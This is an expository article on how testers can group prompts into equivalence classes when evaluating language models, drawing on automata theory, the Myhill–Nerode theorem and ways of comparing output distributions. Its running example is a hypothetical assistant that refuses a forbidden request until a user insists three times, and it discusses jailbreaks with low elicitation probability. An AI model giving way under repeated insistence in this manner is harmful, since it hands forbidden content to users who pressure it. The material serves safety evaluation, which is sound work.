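# When Two Prompts Count as Equivalent in Testing a Language Model

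## Why testers group prompts into classes

A large language model, the kind of program behind chat assistants and coding tools, takes in a text, called the prompt, and produces more text in response. Developers and outside testers check a model by sending it prompts and judging its responses, for example whether an answer is correct or whether the model declines to help with a weapon. They can try only a tiny fraction of the prompts users might send, so each tested prompt has to stand for many untested ones. Anyone who reports that a model passed is therefore making an assumption about which prompts are interchangeable. An equivalence relation makes that assumption explicit in mathematical terms, and software testers have long used equivalence relations to choose inputs for ordinary programs. Whether this approach also works for language models depends on how they turn a prompt into a response.

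### From prompt to response

A model reads tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Many developers build the vocabulary by byte-pair encoding, which repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols into a new symbol. Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2026) illustrate this in *Large Language Models* with the string abcababc. The most frequent pair is ab, so it becomes a new symbol d and the string becomes dcddc. The most frequent pair is then dc, which becomes e, leaving ede. On a large body of English text, the same procedure turns most common words into single tokens.

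Write $\Sigma$ for the vocabulary and $\Sigma^*$ for the set of all finite strings of tokens. Carrasco, Mayr and Yovine (2024), in *Congruence-based Learning of Probabilistic Deterministic Finite Automata*, define a language model as a total function

$$\mathcal{M}: \Sigma^* \to \Delta(\Sigma_\$)$$

where $\Sigma_\$$ is the vocabulary plus a symbol for "end of text", and $\Delta(\Sigma_\$)$ is the set of probability distributions over it. For a string $u$ and a token $\sigma$, $\mathcal{M}(u)(\sigma)$ is the probability that $\sigma$ comes next after $u$. "Total" means that every string has such a distribution, gibberish included.

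The software produces a response by drawing one token from the distribution, appending it to the text and running the model again on the longer text, until it draws the end symbol. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from everything before it. *Heads or Tails* (2025) treats the drawing as a separate function, which takes the distribution and a random number between 0 and 1 and returns a token. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and "no" 0.3, a random number up to 0.7 yields "yes" and a larger one yields "no". Fixing the random numbers and the lengths of input and output in advance makes the whole procedure a deterministic function from strings to strings. With fresh random numbers, the same prompt can get a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next.

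Operators can also use a setting called temperature to change the distribution before a token is drawn. As *States of LLM-generated Texts and Phase Transitions between them* (2025) explains, a temperature below 1 moves probability towards tokens that were already likely, and one above 1 moves it towards unlikely tokens. A test result therefore describes a model at particular sampling settings.

A deployed model can read only a limited number of tokens at once, called its context window. According to Baptista and colleagues, the limit is 4,096 tokens for Meta's Llama 2 and up to 128,000 for later Llama models. A function on all of $\Sigma^*$ therefore idealises any real product.

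A conversation is also a single string, in which the user's text alternates with the model's. Special tokens mark whose turn it is, and a system prompt with the operator's standing instructions often comes first. The model rereads the whole string for each new reply, and the earlier parts can affect that reply considerably. For example, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, found in tests of its Mythos 5.1 model that safety instructions in the system prompt improved how it handled harmful requests, both in single exchanges and in longer conversations. So "prompt" here means everything the model has read up to a given point, and a continuation is any text that may follow it, including later user turns and the model's output.

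With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $100{,}000^{20} = 10^{100}$ prompts of exactly 20 tokens, which is about one sentence. A machine testing a billion prompts a second since the Big Bang would have tested roughly $4 \times 10^{26}$ of them. Most of those strings are nonsense, but even if only ten tokens made sense at each position, there would be $10^{20}$ prompts, and the same machine would need more than 3,000 years to test them. Actual test sets contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while models in use receive billions a day, according to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025).

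### Relations, classes and representatives

A relation between inputs is an equivalence relation if it meets three conditions. Every input is related to itself (reflexivity). If $a$ is related to $b$, then $b$ is related to $a$ (symmetry). And if $a$ is related to $b$ and $b$ to $c$, then $a$ is related to $c$ (transitivity).

*Equivalence Class Testing* (Cantone, 2020), a technical report from a US Navy weapons centre, gives the example of 1,000 line segments in a plane, where two segments are related if they are parallel. This relation sorts the segments into groups, with each segment in exactly one group. Such a division is called a partition, and each group is an equivalence class. If the segments point in seven directions, there are seven classes, and someone studying the angles between the lines needs only one segment from each class, called its representative.

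The groups stay separate because of transitivity. In another of Cantone's examples, two numbers are related if they differ by at most 2. Then 3 is related to 5 and 5 is related to 7, but 3 is not related to 7, so any choice of group for 5 is arbitrary. The same problem arises with prompts, because the natural way to compare two outputs of a language model is to ask whether they are close enough.

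"Ends in the same token" and "has the same number of tokens" are both equivalence relations on prompts. The number of classes in a relation is called its index. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the first relation has index 100,000 (leaving aside the empty prompt). The second has one class for each possible length, so its index is finite if a context window limits prompt length and infinite if prompts can be any length.

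One relation is finer than another, and the other coarser, if any two inputs related by the first are also related by the second. Each class of the coarser relation is then a union of classes of the finer one. The finest relation puts every prompt in its own class, which saves no tests. The coarsest puts all prompts in one class, so one test would be enough if they really were equivalent. A tester can also combine two relations, for example by requiring both the same last token and the same length, and the result is at least as fine as either. A coarser relation needs fewer tests, but the tester must assume that each representative's result holds for more prompts.

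### What equivalence partitioning assumes

Equivalence partitioning is the practice of dividing a program's inputs into classes and testing a representative of each. DO-178C, the guidance for software in aircraft, applies it to numerical inputs, which developers should test with values from valid classes, with values at the boundaries, and separately with invalid values. Under its definition, testing one value in an equivalence class is equivalent to testing any other, but the definition gives no method for finding such classes. Cantone proposes calling two inputs equivalent if they drive the program along the same code path, and concludes that this produces exactly the partition DO-178C describes.

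A program can handle one input correctly and fail on another that follows the same code path. *Testing*, a set of lecture slides by Ernst from the University of Washington, gives the example of a function meant to return the absolute value of a whole number. It should flip the sign of every number below 0, but the programmer has written "below −2". The faulty program has two code paths, one for numbers below −2 and one for all the rest. A tester who tries −3 and 3 covers both paths and gets two right answers, but the program fails on −2 and −1, which follow the same path as 3. The classes that would have exposed the error are the numbers up to −3, the pair −2 and −1, and the numbers from 0 upwards, but a tester could hardly have chosen them without already knowing about the bug.

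The second code path lacked homogeneity. Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, call a class homogeneous if the program either succeeds on all its members or fails on all of them. Testing one member of a homogeneous class is therefore enough. If a class is not homogeneous, a pass may be luck, so the tester has to try several members of each class. Hamlet and Taylor find that this gives little more confidence than drawing inputs at random from the whole domain.

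One reason this is harder for language models is that code paths are nearly useless as a guide. A standard transformer, the design behind most current models, performs the same sequence of operations on every prompt of a given length, and only the numbers differ, so Cantone's relation would put all $10^{100}$ prompts of 20 tokens into a single class.

It also isn't obvious what it means for a prompt to fail. Jones and colleagues define the elicitation probability of a query as the probability that a sampled response to it shows the behaviour being tested for. They found many queries for which this probability was below 0.01 but above zero, including jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a model's refusals) that the model nearly always refused. If a prompt has an elicitation probability of 0.001, a single trial misses the behaviour 99.9% of the time, but if users send the prompt 10,000 times,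 the chance of at least one bad response is $1 - 0.999^{10{,}000}$, or about 99.995%. A single trial is therefore weak evidence even about the prompt tested. A tester can deal with this by setting a threshold and counting a prompt as failing if its elicitation probability exceeds it. A class is then homogeneous if all its members fall on the same side of the threshold. Whether a class is homogeneous can therefore depend on the threshold chosen. For example, a class whose members range from 0.0005 to 0.005 is homogeneous at a threshold of 0.01 but mixed at 0.001.

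### Three choices behind any relation between prompts

If code paths don't help, the obvious alternative is to compare what the model does. Carrasco and colleagues relate two strings $u$ and $u'$ as follows:

$$u \equiv u' \iff \mathcal{M}(uw) =_{\mathcal{E}} \mathcal{M}(u'w) \ \text{ for all } w \in \Sigma^*$$

Two prompts are equivalent if, for every continuation $w$, appending $w$ to both gives next-token distributions that match in the sense of $\mathcal{E}$. When the observation is instead whether a string belongs to a formal language, the same definition gives the Nerode equivalence, which has finitely many classes exactly when a finite automaton recognises the language (the Myhill–Nerode theorem).

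The formula contains three decisions, and a tester who wants a different relation can change each of them separately:

- what the tester observes (here, the next-token distribution);
- which continuations count (here, all of them);
- how large a difference the tester ignores (here, whatever $\mathcal{E}$ treats as equal).

Consider two prompts, "My name is Ana. What is 2 + 2?" and "My name is Ben. What is 2 + 2?" Suppose a model gives the token "4" a probability of 0.98 after the first and 0.97 after the second. A tester who compares the full distributions exactly must put the prompts in different classes. A tester who looks only at the most likely token, or only at whether a grader marks the answer correct, may put them in the same class, and so may one who compares the full distributions but ignores small differences. Now suppose both conversations continue with the answer "4" and a new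 user turn, "What is my name?" A competent model then answers "Ana" after the first prompt and "Ben" after the second. The added text is called a distinguishing continuation, and the two prompts are not equivalent under any relation that allows it and observes the answer.

Allowing more continuations can only make the relation finer, because two prompts then have more chances to get different responses. Recording less of each response can only make it coarser. Ignoring larger differences also groups more pairs together, but closeness within a fixed margin is in general not an equivalence relation, as Carrasco and colleagues note. With a margin of 2, for example, 5 is close to both 3 and 7, but 3 and 7 are not close to each other.

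The right choices depend on the test. If the tester only wants to know whether a model refuses a request in its first reply, later user turns don't matter, and a relation that accounts for them will split classes for no benefit. The relation still has to account for continuations within that first reply, because the model computes each token from the prompt plus the reply so far. Two prompts that agree on the first token may still lead to a refusal in one case and to instructions in the other.

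### Alike in fact and alike by right

That formula concerns only what a model does. Testers usually start instead with prompts that they think a model should treat the same way, such as two wordings of one question. A set of such prompts is a specification class. The tester defines it, and it stays the same whatever the model does.

*Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) groups sentences by five kinds of similarity, each defined independently of how close the sentences lie inside any model. Depending on the kind, the sentences in a group share their meaning, their syntactic form, the relations they describe (with different people or things filling the roles), their surrounding discourse, or their task or correct response. Each kind has 150 groups, and each group has one anchor sentence and 50 neighbours. Two sentences can share their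 syntactic form and have nothing else in common, so a tester who calls prompts "similar" has to say which kind of similarity should govern the response.

Models might not treat all the prompts in a tester's class alike. *PromptPex* (Sharma, de Halleux and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that extracts rules from a prompt and generates tests of whether a model follows them. One of the paper's prompts asks for the part of speech of a word in a sentence and tells the model to return only the tag. Under that rule, every request about a singular noun should get the same bare tag. The model gpt-oss usually complied, while GPT-3.5 often put "Output:" in front. The two models' behaviour therefore grouped the inputs differently, even though the specification was the same. The rule was also ambiguous, because "return only the part of speech tag" could mean that a model must not spell out the word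 "noun" but may add an explanation.

Ostrand and Balcer write in *The Category-Partition Method for Specifying and Generating Functional Tests* that functional testing aims to find discrepancies between actual and desired behaviour. A model can show such a discrepancy by responding differently to two prompts it should treat alike, as when it refuses a dangerous request in one wording and grants it in another. It may also fail to distinguish prompts that it should treat differently, as when it gives the same tag to a noun and an adverb.

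One prompt can safely stand for another when the two deserve the same response and the model gives both the same response. Neither condition is enough by itself. If two prompts deserve the same response but the model handles them differently, one may pass and the other fail. The same can happen if the model gives both the same response but they deserve different ones. Hamlet and Taylor prove a version of this for ordinary programs. They partition the inputs by the output the program gives, partition them again by the output the specification requires, and intersect the two partitions. Within each resulting class, the program is right about every member or wrong about every member, so one test per class would establish whether the program is correct.

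But the tester doesn't know which of these classes contain any inputs. Hamlet and Taylor give the example of a program that sorts triangles into types by the lengths of their sides. A tester can easily supply an equilateral triangle and see the right answer, but no number of successful tests on other triangles can rule out that the program labels some isosceles triangle equilateral. To know that the class of such triangles is empty, the tester would have to prove that the program never makes that mistake.

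## Prompts with the same future under every continuation

Carrasco and colleagues' relation compares whole next-token distributions, so the tester has to decide when two distributions count as equal. The tester doesn't need to decide this if they record only a yes-or-no fact about each string, such as whether an assistant has complied with a forbidden request. The relation is then the Nerode equivalence. Nerode proved the original theorem about it in *Linear automaton transformations* (1958), and Rabin and Scott published a simpler version a year later in *Finite Automata and Their Decision Problems*.

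Suppose a user has asked a toy assistant for something forbidden. In each later turn, the user either insists on the request (written i) or says something else (written o). The assistant refuses until the user has insisted three times, not necessarily in a row, and complies from then on. Its replies depend only on the user's turns, so a string such as oiio describes a whole conversation. Let $L$ be the set of strings after which the assistant complies, namely those with at least three i's.

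For any language $L$, two strings $x$ and $y$ are Nerode equivalent if

$$x \equiv_L y \iff \text{for all } z \in \Sigma^*:\ (xz \in L \iff yz \in L)$$

A string $z$ is a distinguishing continuation for $x$ and $y$ if exactly one of $xz$ and $yz$ is in $L$. Two strings are equivalent if they have no distinguishing continuation. This relation is clearly reflexive and symmetric, and *The Myhill-Nerode Theorem*, a lecture text from the University of Waterloo, proves that it is also transitive. Suppose $x \equiv_L y$ and $y \equiv_L w$, but some $z$ distinguishes $x$ from $w$. Then exactly one of $xz$ and $wz$ is in $L$, so $z$ must also distinguish $y$ from either $x$ or $w$, which contradicts the assumption.

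The toy assistant has four classes:

| Conversation so far | Reply now | Shortest continuation that brings compliance |
|---|---|---|
| no i | refusal | iii |
| one i | refusal | ii |
| two i's | refusal | i |
| three or more i's | compliance | none needed |

No continuation can separate two conversations in the same row, because the assistant's reply depends only on whether the total has reached three. For conversations in different rows, the shorter of the two continuations in the last column always separates them.

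The openings i and ii both get a refusal now. If the user insists once more, i becomes ii and gets another refusal, while ii becomes iii and gets the forbidden content. A tester who compared only current replies would put i and ii in one class, together with oooo and the empty conversation, and might test just one of them.

### How late a difference can appear

One extra turn separates i from ii, but other pairs need far more. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a variant of Connect-4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. A string is a sequence of column numbers, and it is valid if no disc goes into a full column. If the board has 1,000 rows, any sequence of 999 moves is valid whether the board starts empty or with a single disc in column 1. The shortest continuation that separates these two positions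 is 1,000 discs in column 1, which fit only on the empty board.

A program that picks one of the seven columns at random and keeps no record of the board will therefore look almost perfect to anyone who checks only its next move. Vafa and colleagues calculate that its choice is valid in more than 99% of positions on the 1,000-row board.

They found a similar gap in transformers that they trained on turn-by-turn directions from taxi rides in Manhattan. The models proposed a legal next turn nearly 100% of the time. To compare longer continuations, the researchers checked whether a model allowed the same further directions after two routes ending at the same intersection. For routes ending at different intersections, they checked whether it identified the directions that were legal from only one of them. By these measures the models were very far from having recovered the street map, and their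 route planning broke down when the researchers introduced detours. The result shows that agreement on the next step can be nearly perfect even when longer continuations differ. It doesn't measure how often this happens with two prompts to a chat assistant, because the models were trained only on directions, in a domain with known states.

### Adding the same text to both prompts

If two prompts are Nerode equivalent, they remain equivalent after we append the same text to both. Suppose $x \equiv_L y$, and let $w$ be the appended text. For any continuation $z$, the text $wz$ is itself a continuation of $x$ and $y$, so $xwz$ is in $L$ exactly when $ywz$ is. Therefore $xw \equiv_L yw$.

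An equivalence relation with this property is a congruence. Rabin and Scott call the property right invariance and reserve "congruence" for relations that also hold when the same text is added in front of both prompts. "Gets the same reply now" is an equivalence relation but not a congruence, since i and ii get the same reply, but adding i to the end of each gives ii and iii, which get different replies.

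Two conversations in the same Nerode class remain equivalent whatever the user says next, so a tester can follow one through every later turn and skip the other. A test of whether a string belongs to $L$ also gives the same result for every string in a class, because the empty text is one of the continuations.

No coarser relation has both of these properties. If a congruence has classes that each lie wholly inside or wholly outside $L$, and it relates $x$ and $y$, then it also relates $xz$ and $yz$ for every $z$. Both are therefore in $L$ or neither is, so $x \equiv_L y$. Every such congruence is thus at least as fine as the Nerode equivalence, so a tester who wants one conversation to represent another under every continuation needs at least as many classes as the Nerode equivalence has.

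### The Myhill–Nerode theorem

A deterministic finite automaton is a machine with a finite set of states. It starts in a fixed state, reads a string one symbol at a time, and after each symbol moves to a state that depends only on its current state and that symbol. Some states are accepting, and the automaton accepts a string if it is in one of them after reading the whole string. A language is regular if some finite automaton accepts exactly the strings in it.

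According to the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a language is regular if and only if its Nerode equivalence has finitely many classes. The number of classes is then the smallest number of states an automaton for the language can have.

One direction starts from an automaton with $k$ states that accepts $L$. If $x$ and $y$ take it to the same state, then so do $xz$ and $yz$ for every $z$, because each later state depends only on the current state and the remaining input. The automaton therefore accepts both $xz$ and $yz$ or neither, so $x \equiv_L y$. Minea (2019), in *Myhill-Nerode Theorem*, finishes with the pigeonhole principle. Among any $k+1$ strings, two must lead to the same state and are therefore equivalent, so there are at most $k$ classes.

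For the other direction, suppose the Nerode equivalence has finitely many classes, and write $[x]$ for the class of $x$. Build an automaton with one state for each class:

- the starting state is the class of the empty string;
- from state $[x]$, the symbol $a$ leads to state $[xa]$;
- state $[x]$ is accepting if $x$ is in $L$.

The rule for moving between states doesn't depend on which member of the class we call $x$, because the relation is a congruence, meaning that if $x \equiv_L y$, then $xa \equiv_L ya$. By induction on length, the automaton is in state $[x]$ after reading $x$, so it accepts $x$ exactly when $x$ is in $L$. It has one state per class, and by the pigeonhole argument no automaton for $L$ can have fewer.

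Pin (2025), in *Mathematical Foundations of Automata Theory*, builds the same machine differently, taking each state to be a set of continuations. The state after $u$ is the set of all $v$ for which $uv$ is in $L$. The toy assistant's starting state is the set of strings with at least three i's. After one i, the state is the set of strings with at least two, and after three i's it is the set of all strings. Pin also proves that any automaton for $L$ turns into this one if we remove unreachable states, add any missing transitions and merge states with the same set of continuations. The minimal automaton is therefore unique apart from the names of its states.

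Suppose the toy assistant is built with a counter that stops at five, so it has six states, numbered 0 to 5, and complies in states 3, 4 and 5. Minea describes a procedure called partition refinement that finds redundant states. It begins with two groups, the refusing states {0, 1, 2} and the complying states {3, 4, 5}, and splits a group whenever some symbol takes its members to different groups. The symbol i takes state 2 to the complying group but keeps 0 and 1 in the refusing group, so 2 splits off. In the next round, i takes 1 to state 2 and 0 to state 1, which are now in different groups, so 0 and 1 separate. States 3, 4 and 5 never separate, so four groups remain.

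The procedure starts by grouping prompts that have the same present output, and each round compares outputs one turn further ahead. Each round that splits a group adds at least one to the original two, so with $n$ classes (and $n$ at least 2) the splitting ends after at most $n-2$ rounds. A tester who knew that an assistant had at most $n$ classes would never need a distinguishing continuation longer than $n-2$ turns. "Every continuation" then becomes a finite list, although the list may be far too long to test, as with the 1,000-row Connect-4 board, which has about $10^{21}$ positions.

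A language can also have infinitely many classes, and then no finite automaton accepts it. Rabin and Scott's example is the set of strings made of some number of 0s, then a 1, then the same number of 0s. If $n$ and $m$ differ, adding a 1 followed by $n$ 0s to an opening of $n$ 0s gives a string in the language, but adding it to an opening of $m$ 0s does not, so each number of opening 0s has its own class.

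### Transcripts without violations

Safety testers often want to know whether a transcript contains a violation, such as the disclosure of a password. *On Safety Properties and Their Monitoring* (Roşu, 2012) defines a safety property over finite sequences as a prefix-closed set, which is a set that contains every beginning of each sequence in it. If $S$ is the set of transcripts without violations, prefix closure means that nothing said later can undo a violation.

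If two transcripts $x$ and $y$ each contain a violation, then $xz$ and $yz$ are both outside $S$ for every continuation $z$, so $x$ and $y$ are equivalent. All violating transcripts therefore fall into a single class, whatever the violation was and however it came about. The class contains no clean transcripts, because the empty continuation separates a clean transcript from a violating one.

If compliance is the violation in the toy assistant, $S$ is the set of strings with fewer than three i's, which is the complement of $L$. Taking the complement swaps every yes and no, so it leaves the Nerode equivalence unchanged. The assistant has the same four classes as before, and the last row of the table is the violating class.

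Roşu's example is a one-time access key, which a client may activate, then use at most once, then close. Only five sequences of events obey this rule, counting the empty one. The Nerode equivalence also has five classes: nothing has happened yet, the key is active and unused, it is active and used, it is closed, or the client has broken the rule. The sequences "activate, close" and "activate, use, close" are in the same class because any further event after either one would break the rule. If the rule is relaxed to allow any number of uses, infinitely many sequences obey it, but there are only four classes because the two "active" ones merge.

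The key's classes depend only on the rule, so they would be the same for every client. They determine which events are still allowed but not which events a particular client will produce. The toy assistant's classes describe the assistant itself, because the strings contain only the user's turns and the assistant's behaviour determines which strings end in a violation. A tester can do the same with a real model by fixing its random numbers, so that the user's turns determine its replies. With fresh random numbers on each run, each string has a probability of violation instead of a yes or no, and the relation needs a probabilistic version.

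Some requirements aren't safety properties. For conversations that could go on forever, *Model Checking of Safety Properties* (1999) defines a safety property as one for which every violating sequence has a finite "bad prefix", a beginning that no continuation can repair. "The assistant eventually answers the question" doesn't qualify, since an answer could always come in the next turn. Grouping all transcripts that contain a violation into one class also depends on asking whether a violation has ever occurred. If the tester asks only whether the latest reply is a violation, the transcripts of a model that lapses once and then refuses again and a model that keeps complying can fall into different classes.

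The collapse also does not limit the number of classes among clean transcripts. Roşu proves that there are as many safety properties as real numbers, whereas finite automata can all be arranged in one numbered list. Most safety properties are therefore not recognized by any finite automaton, which means they have infinitely many Nerode classes.

### What a test for violations leaves out

Recording less of each response can only make an equivalence relation coarser. In *Lifted State Hypothesis in Large Language Models*, Park and Choi (2026) represent what is recorded with an observation map, a function that keeps only the distinctions relevant to the behaviour under study. The map might keep a whole probability distribution or only a decision.

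A map that keeps only violations can give a much coarser relation than one that keeps the full output. Suppose each user of the toy assistant starts by giving one of 1,000 names, and the assistant uses that name in all its replies. If the tester compares complete replies, the conversations that begin this way fall into 4,000 classes, one for each combination of a name and a row of the table. If the tester records only violations, giving a name counts as another o, and there are still four classes. A model that never commits a violation has exactly one class under this second map, however varied its output.

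A single test would be enough for such a model, but a tester could know that it had a single class only by already knowing that it was safe. The main limit on using the relation directly is that two prompts are in the same Nerode class only if no continuation separates them, and a tester can try only some continuations. If a hundred continuations fail to separate two prompts, that is evidence that the prompts are equivalent. It is proof only if the tester has a bound on the number of classes and has tried every continuation up to the length that bound implies.

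The single violating class also hides differences that may matter, such as whether the assistant let slip one detail or wrote out full instructions. A tester who cares how bad a violation is, or whether the assistant stops after the first one, has to record more than whether a violation occurred.

Park and Choi define equivalence between inputs only for fixed model parameters, so further training can change the classes. They taught language models a broad arithmetic rule based on remainders, leaving out one subtype of cases, and the models often applied the rule to that subtype too. They then gave the models examples showing that the subtype was an exception, while repeating the earlier examples. The models also changed answers that should have stayed the same. An update meant to split one class can therefore change answers to prompts outside the intended part, which is a reason to check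 old classes again after each update.

### Text in front of the prompt

So far, all the added text has come after the prompt. But a prompt tested by itself may later follow a system prompt or an earlier exchange, and Nerode equivalence doesn't guarantee that two prompts will remain equivalent in that case.

A different assistant complies once the user has insisted in two consecutive turns, and keeps complying afterwards. For this assistant, the openings i and oi are equivalent, because both end in i and neither contains two in a row, so the same continuations bring compliance. Adding an i in front of each makes them no longer equivalent, because the assistant complies after ii but refuses after ioi.

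The relation that covers this case allows text on both sides:

$$u \sim_L v \iff \text{for all } x, y \in \Sigma^*:\ (xuy \in L \iff xvy \in L)$$

Two strings are related by the syntactic congruence if, for every text $x$, they are Nerode equivalent after $x$ is put in front of both. Since $x$ may be empty, the syntactic congruence is at least as fine as the Nerode equivalence. Pin traces the idea to Schützenberger in 1956, while Rabin and Scott credit Myhill with the theorem that a language is regular exactly when this relation has finitely many classes.

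For the three-insistence assistant the two relations coincide, because only the total number of i's matters. For the assistant that needs two in a row, they differ. The Nerode equivalence has three classes: strings with two consecutive i's, strings without them that end in i, and strings without them that don't end in i. The syntactic congruence has six. One class contains every string with two consecutive i's, and another contains only the empty string. The remaining strings form four classes, according to whether they begin with i and whether they end with i. The beginning matters for the syntactic congruence because the text placed in front of a string may end in i, and if the string begins with i, that makes two in a row.

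Rabin and Scott's proof shows how large the number of classes can get. The text in front of a string may leave an automaton in any of its states, so two strings are equivalent if they take the automaton to the same destination from each starting state. With $r$ states, there are $r$ possible destinations from each of $r$ starting states, which gives at most $r^r$ classes, or 27 for three states and ten billion for ten. Rabin and Scott recommend the one-sided relation because it never has more classes than the automaton has states.

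A tester who knows the exact system prompt $p$ can usually avoid the larger number by placing $p$ in front of both prompts and checking whether $pu$ and $pv$ are Nerode equivalent. The two-sided relation is needed when the text in front varies, for example when a developer tests a message once and expects the result to hold at any point in any conversation. With the assistant that needs two i's in a row, a tester who used oi to represent i would see a refusal after an earlier i and miss that i itself gets the forbidden content there.

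## Prompts with nearly the same response distribution

Unlike the toy assistants, a model that samples its tokens can give different replies to the same conversation, so a tester has to go back to Carrasco and colleagues' relation and choose how to compare next-token distributions. Under the strictest comparison, exact equality, a difference in the tenth decimal place after a single continuation separates two prompts, so the classes may be too small to save any tests. A tester therefore wants to ignore small differences, but some ways of doing so don't produce classes.

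### Why a threshold gives no classes

The simplest approach is to fix a threshold $t$ and call two distributions close if no token's probability differs by more than $t$:

$$\max_{\sigma \in \Sigma_\$} |\delta(\sigma) - \delta'(\sigma)| \le t$$

Suppose a model can only produce the token a or end the text, and let $t$ be 0.15. If a has probability 0.4 after one prompt, 0.5 after a second and 0.6 after a third, then the second prompt is close to both of the others, but the first and third are 0.2 apart, so closeness isn't transitive.

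The tester can require that the two prompts' response distributions stay close whatever text is appended to both. Prompts related in this way stay related when the same text is appended to both, for the same reason as under the Nerode equivalence. The relation still isn't transitive in general, so it is a tolerance relation but not always a congruence, which is a transitive tolerance relation.

A tester could still form groups by hand, checking that all the members of each group are close to one another. But 0.5 can go with 0.4, with 0.6 or in a group of its own, and the threshold doesn't determine which. Carrasco and colleagues give the example of a machine whose three states have these distributions. Once continuations count, there are still three classes if 0.5 is grouped with 0.4, but only two if it is grouped with 0.6. Two testers with the same model and threshold could therefore report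 different numbers of classes.

Merging all prompts connected by a chain of close neighbours would be worse. With a threshold of 0.15, seven steps can take the probability of compliance from 0 to 1, so a prompt the model never complies with could end up in the same class as one it always complies with. Bian and Abate (2017) show in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence* that a definition of approximate equivalence from earlier literature has this flaw. Their counterexample has a row of states in which neighbours differ by at most some small $\varepsilon$, and two starting states that lead to opposite ends of the row. The definition counts the two starting states as equivalent, although one is certain to reach a given goal within two steps and the other cannot.

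### Comparisons that do give classes

Quantised equivalence avoids the problem by dividing the range from 0 to 1 into $\kappa$ equal intervals. Two distributions count as equal if each token's probability falls in the same interval under both. With three intervals, the token probabilities 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 all lie between 1/3 and 2/3, as do the matching probabilities of ending the text, so the three distributions are in one class. This relation is transitive, so requiring it after every continuation gives a congruence and a unique partition.

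However, quantising separates some distributions that are almost the same. With three intervals, probabilities of 0.33 and 0.34 fall in different intervals, while 0.34 and 0.66 fall in the same one. Two distributions in the same class differ by at most $1/\kappa$ on any token. To guarantee a difference of at most 0.15, the tester needs at least seven intervals, and with seven, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 all fall in different ones.

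Increasing the number of intervals doesn't always make the relation finer. With two equal intervals, 0.4 and 0.6 fall in different intervals, but with three they fall in the same one. A tester who wants a finer relation can split each existing interval, for example by going from three to six.

Other comparisons look at the order of the tokens. Mayr, Yovine and colleagues (2023), in *A Congruence-based Approach to Active Automata Learning from Neural Language Models*, apply three comparisons to five distributions over the tokens 0 and 1 and the end symbol:

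| | 0 | 1 | end | Two intervals | Ranking | Top token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7/16 | 6/16 | 3/16 | all below 1/2 | 0, 1, end | 0 |
| B | 6/16 | 7/16 | 3/16 | all below 1/2 | 1, 0, end | 1 |
| C | 6/16 | 3/16 | 7/16 | all below 1/2 | end, 0, 1 | end |
| D | 4/16 | 2/16 | 10/16 | end above 1/2 | end, 0, 1 | end |
| E | 2/16 | 4/16 | 10/16 | end above 1/2 | end, 1, 0 | end |

Using two intervals gives two classes, using the ranking gives four, and using the top token gives three. A and B differ by only 1/16 on each of two tokens, but they have different rankings and different top tokens. C and D have the same ranking, although their probabilities of ending differ by 3/16.

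The number of classes changes when the comparison also covers what follows each prompt. Mayr and colleagues build a five-state machine with one of these distributions in each state. The two-interval comparison puts all five states in different classes. For example, it doesn't distinguish distributions A and B, but reading 1 twice leads from one of their states to the state with C and from the other to the state with E, and it does distinguish C and E. Comparing by ranking gives four classes of states, and comparing by top token gives three. So the two-interval comparison has the fewest classes of distributions but the most classes of prompts here. This can happen because neither the two-interval comparison nor the top-token comparison is finer than the other. If one comparison is finer than another, its classes of prompts are finer too.

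Carrasco and colleagues also define top-r equivalence, under which two distributions are equivalent if their $r$ most likely tokens are the same, in any order. Support equivalence requires only that the same tokens have a probability above zero. Like the relations based on quantising and ranking, these are equivalence relations on distributions, so each gives a congruence when the tester requires agreement after every continuation.

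All of them can hide a difference that matters for safety. Suppose a model receives two wordings of a dangerous request. After the first, it starts a refusal with probability 0.7 and starts to comply with probability 0.3. After the second, the probabilities are 0.999 and 0.001. Suppose also that each kind of reply has a single opening token and that no other token is possible. Both prompts then give the same ranking, the same support and, for every $r$, the same top-r set. Three intervals don't separate them either, since 0.7 and 0.999 fall in the highest interval and 0.3 and 0.001 in the lowest. The threshold of 0.15 does separate them. If the prompts also agree after every continuation, a tester who relied on any of the four equivalences could test the second prompt, see a long run of refusals and apply the result to the first, after which the model starts to comply 30% of the time.

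Each comparison still suits some purpose. If the operator always picks the most likely token, two prompts that have the same top token after every continuation get identical responses. Mayr and colleagues describe an anomaly detector that flags a sequence if any symbol was outside the model's top $r$ predictions at that point. Detectors built on two top-$r$ equivalent models flag the same sequences. An ordinary transformer gives every token a probability above zero, so support equivalence puts all prompts in one class. Support equivalence becomes informative when software rules out certain tokens, for example to force the output into a fixed format.

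Testers often care about a judge's verdict on the whole response, where the judge may be a person or another model. Let $p(u)$ be the elicitation probability of $u$ for responses the judge calls violations, which testers must estimate from samples. They can treat two prompts as equivalent if $p$ is above 0.01 for both or for neither, and require this after every continuation. The result is again a congruence, because the argument needs only an equivalence relation that holds after every continuation, whether the tester compares next-token distributions or verdicts. If the tester checks only the first reply, verdict equivalence is still an equivalence relation but in general not a congruence, as with openings i and ii in the toy assistant. If the tester instead requires the two values of $p$ to differ by at most 0.01, the relation becomes a tolerance.

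Verdict equivalence distinguishes the two wordings above, assuming that compliance is a violation and that the model completes the response it begins. It is therefore closer to what a safety tester wants than a comparison of rankings or intervals. But it misses any difference the judge overlooks, and it distinguishes a prompt with a violation probability of 0.0099 from one with 0.0101.

### When a model has finitely many classes

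A model is regular under a given comparison if its relation has finitely many classes. Regular models correspond to finite machines that have a next-token distribution at each state, instead of an accept-or-reject label, and move to one definite next state on each token. Carrasco and colleagues prove a counterpart of the Myhill–Nerode theorem for these machines. For any equivalence on distributions, a model is regular exactly when some such machine gives a distribution equivalent to the model's after every string. The smallest such machine has one state per class.

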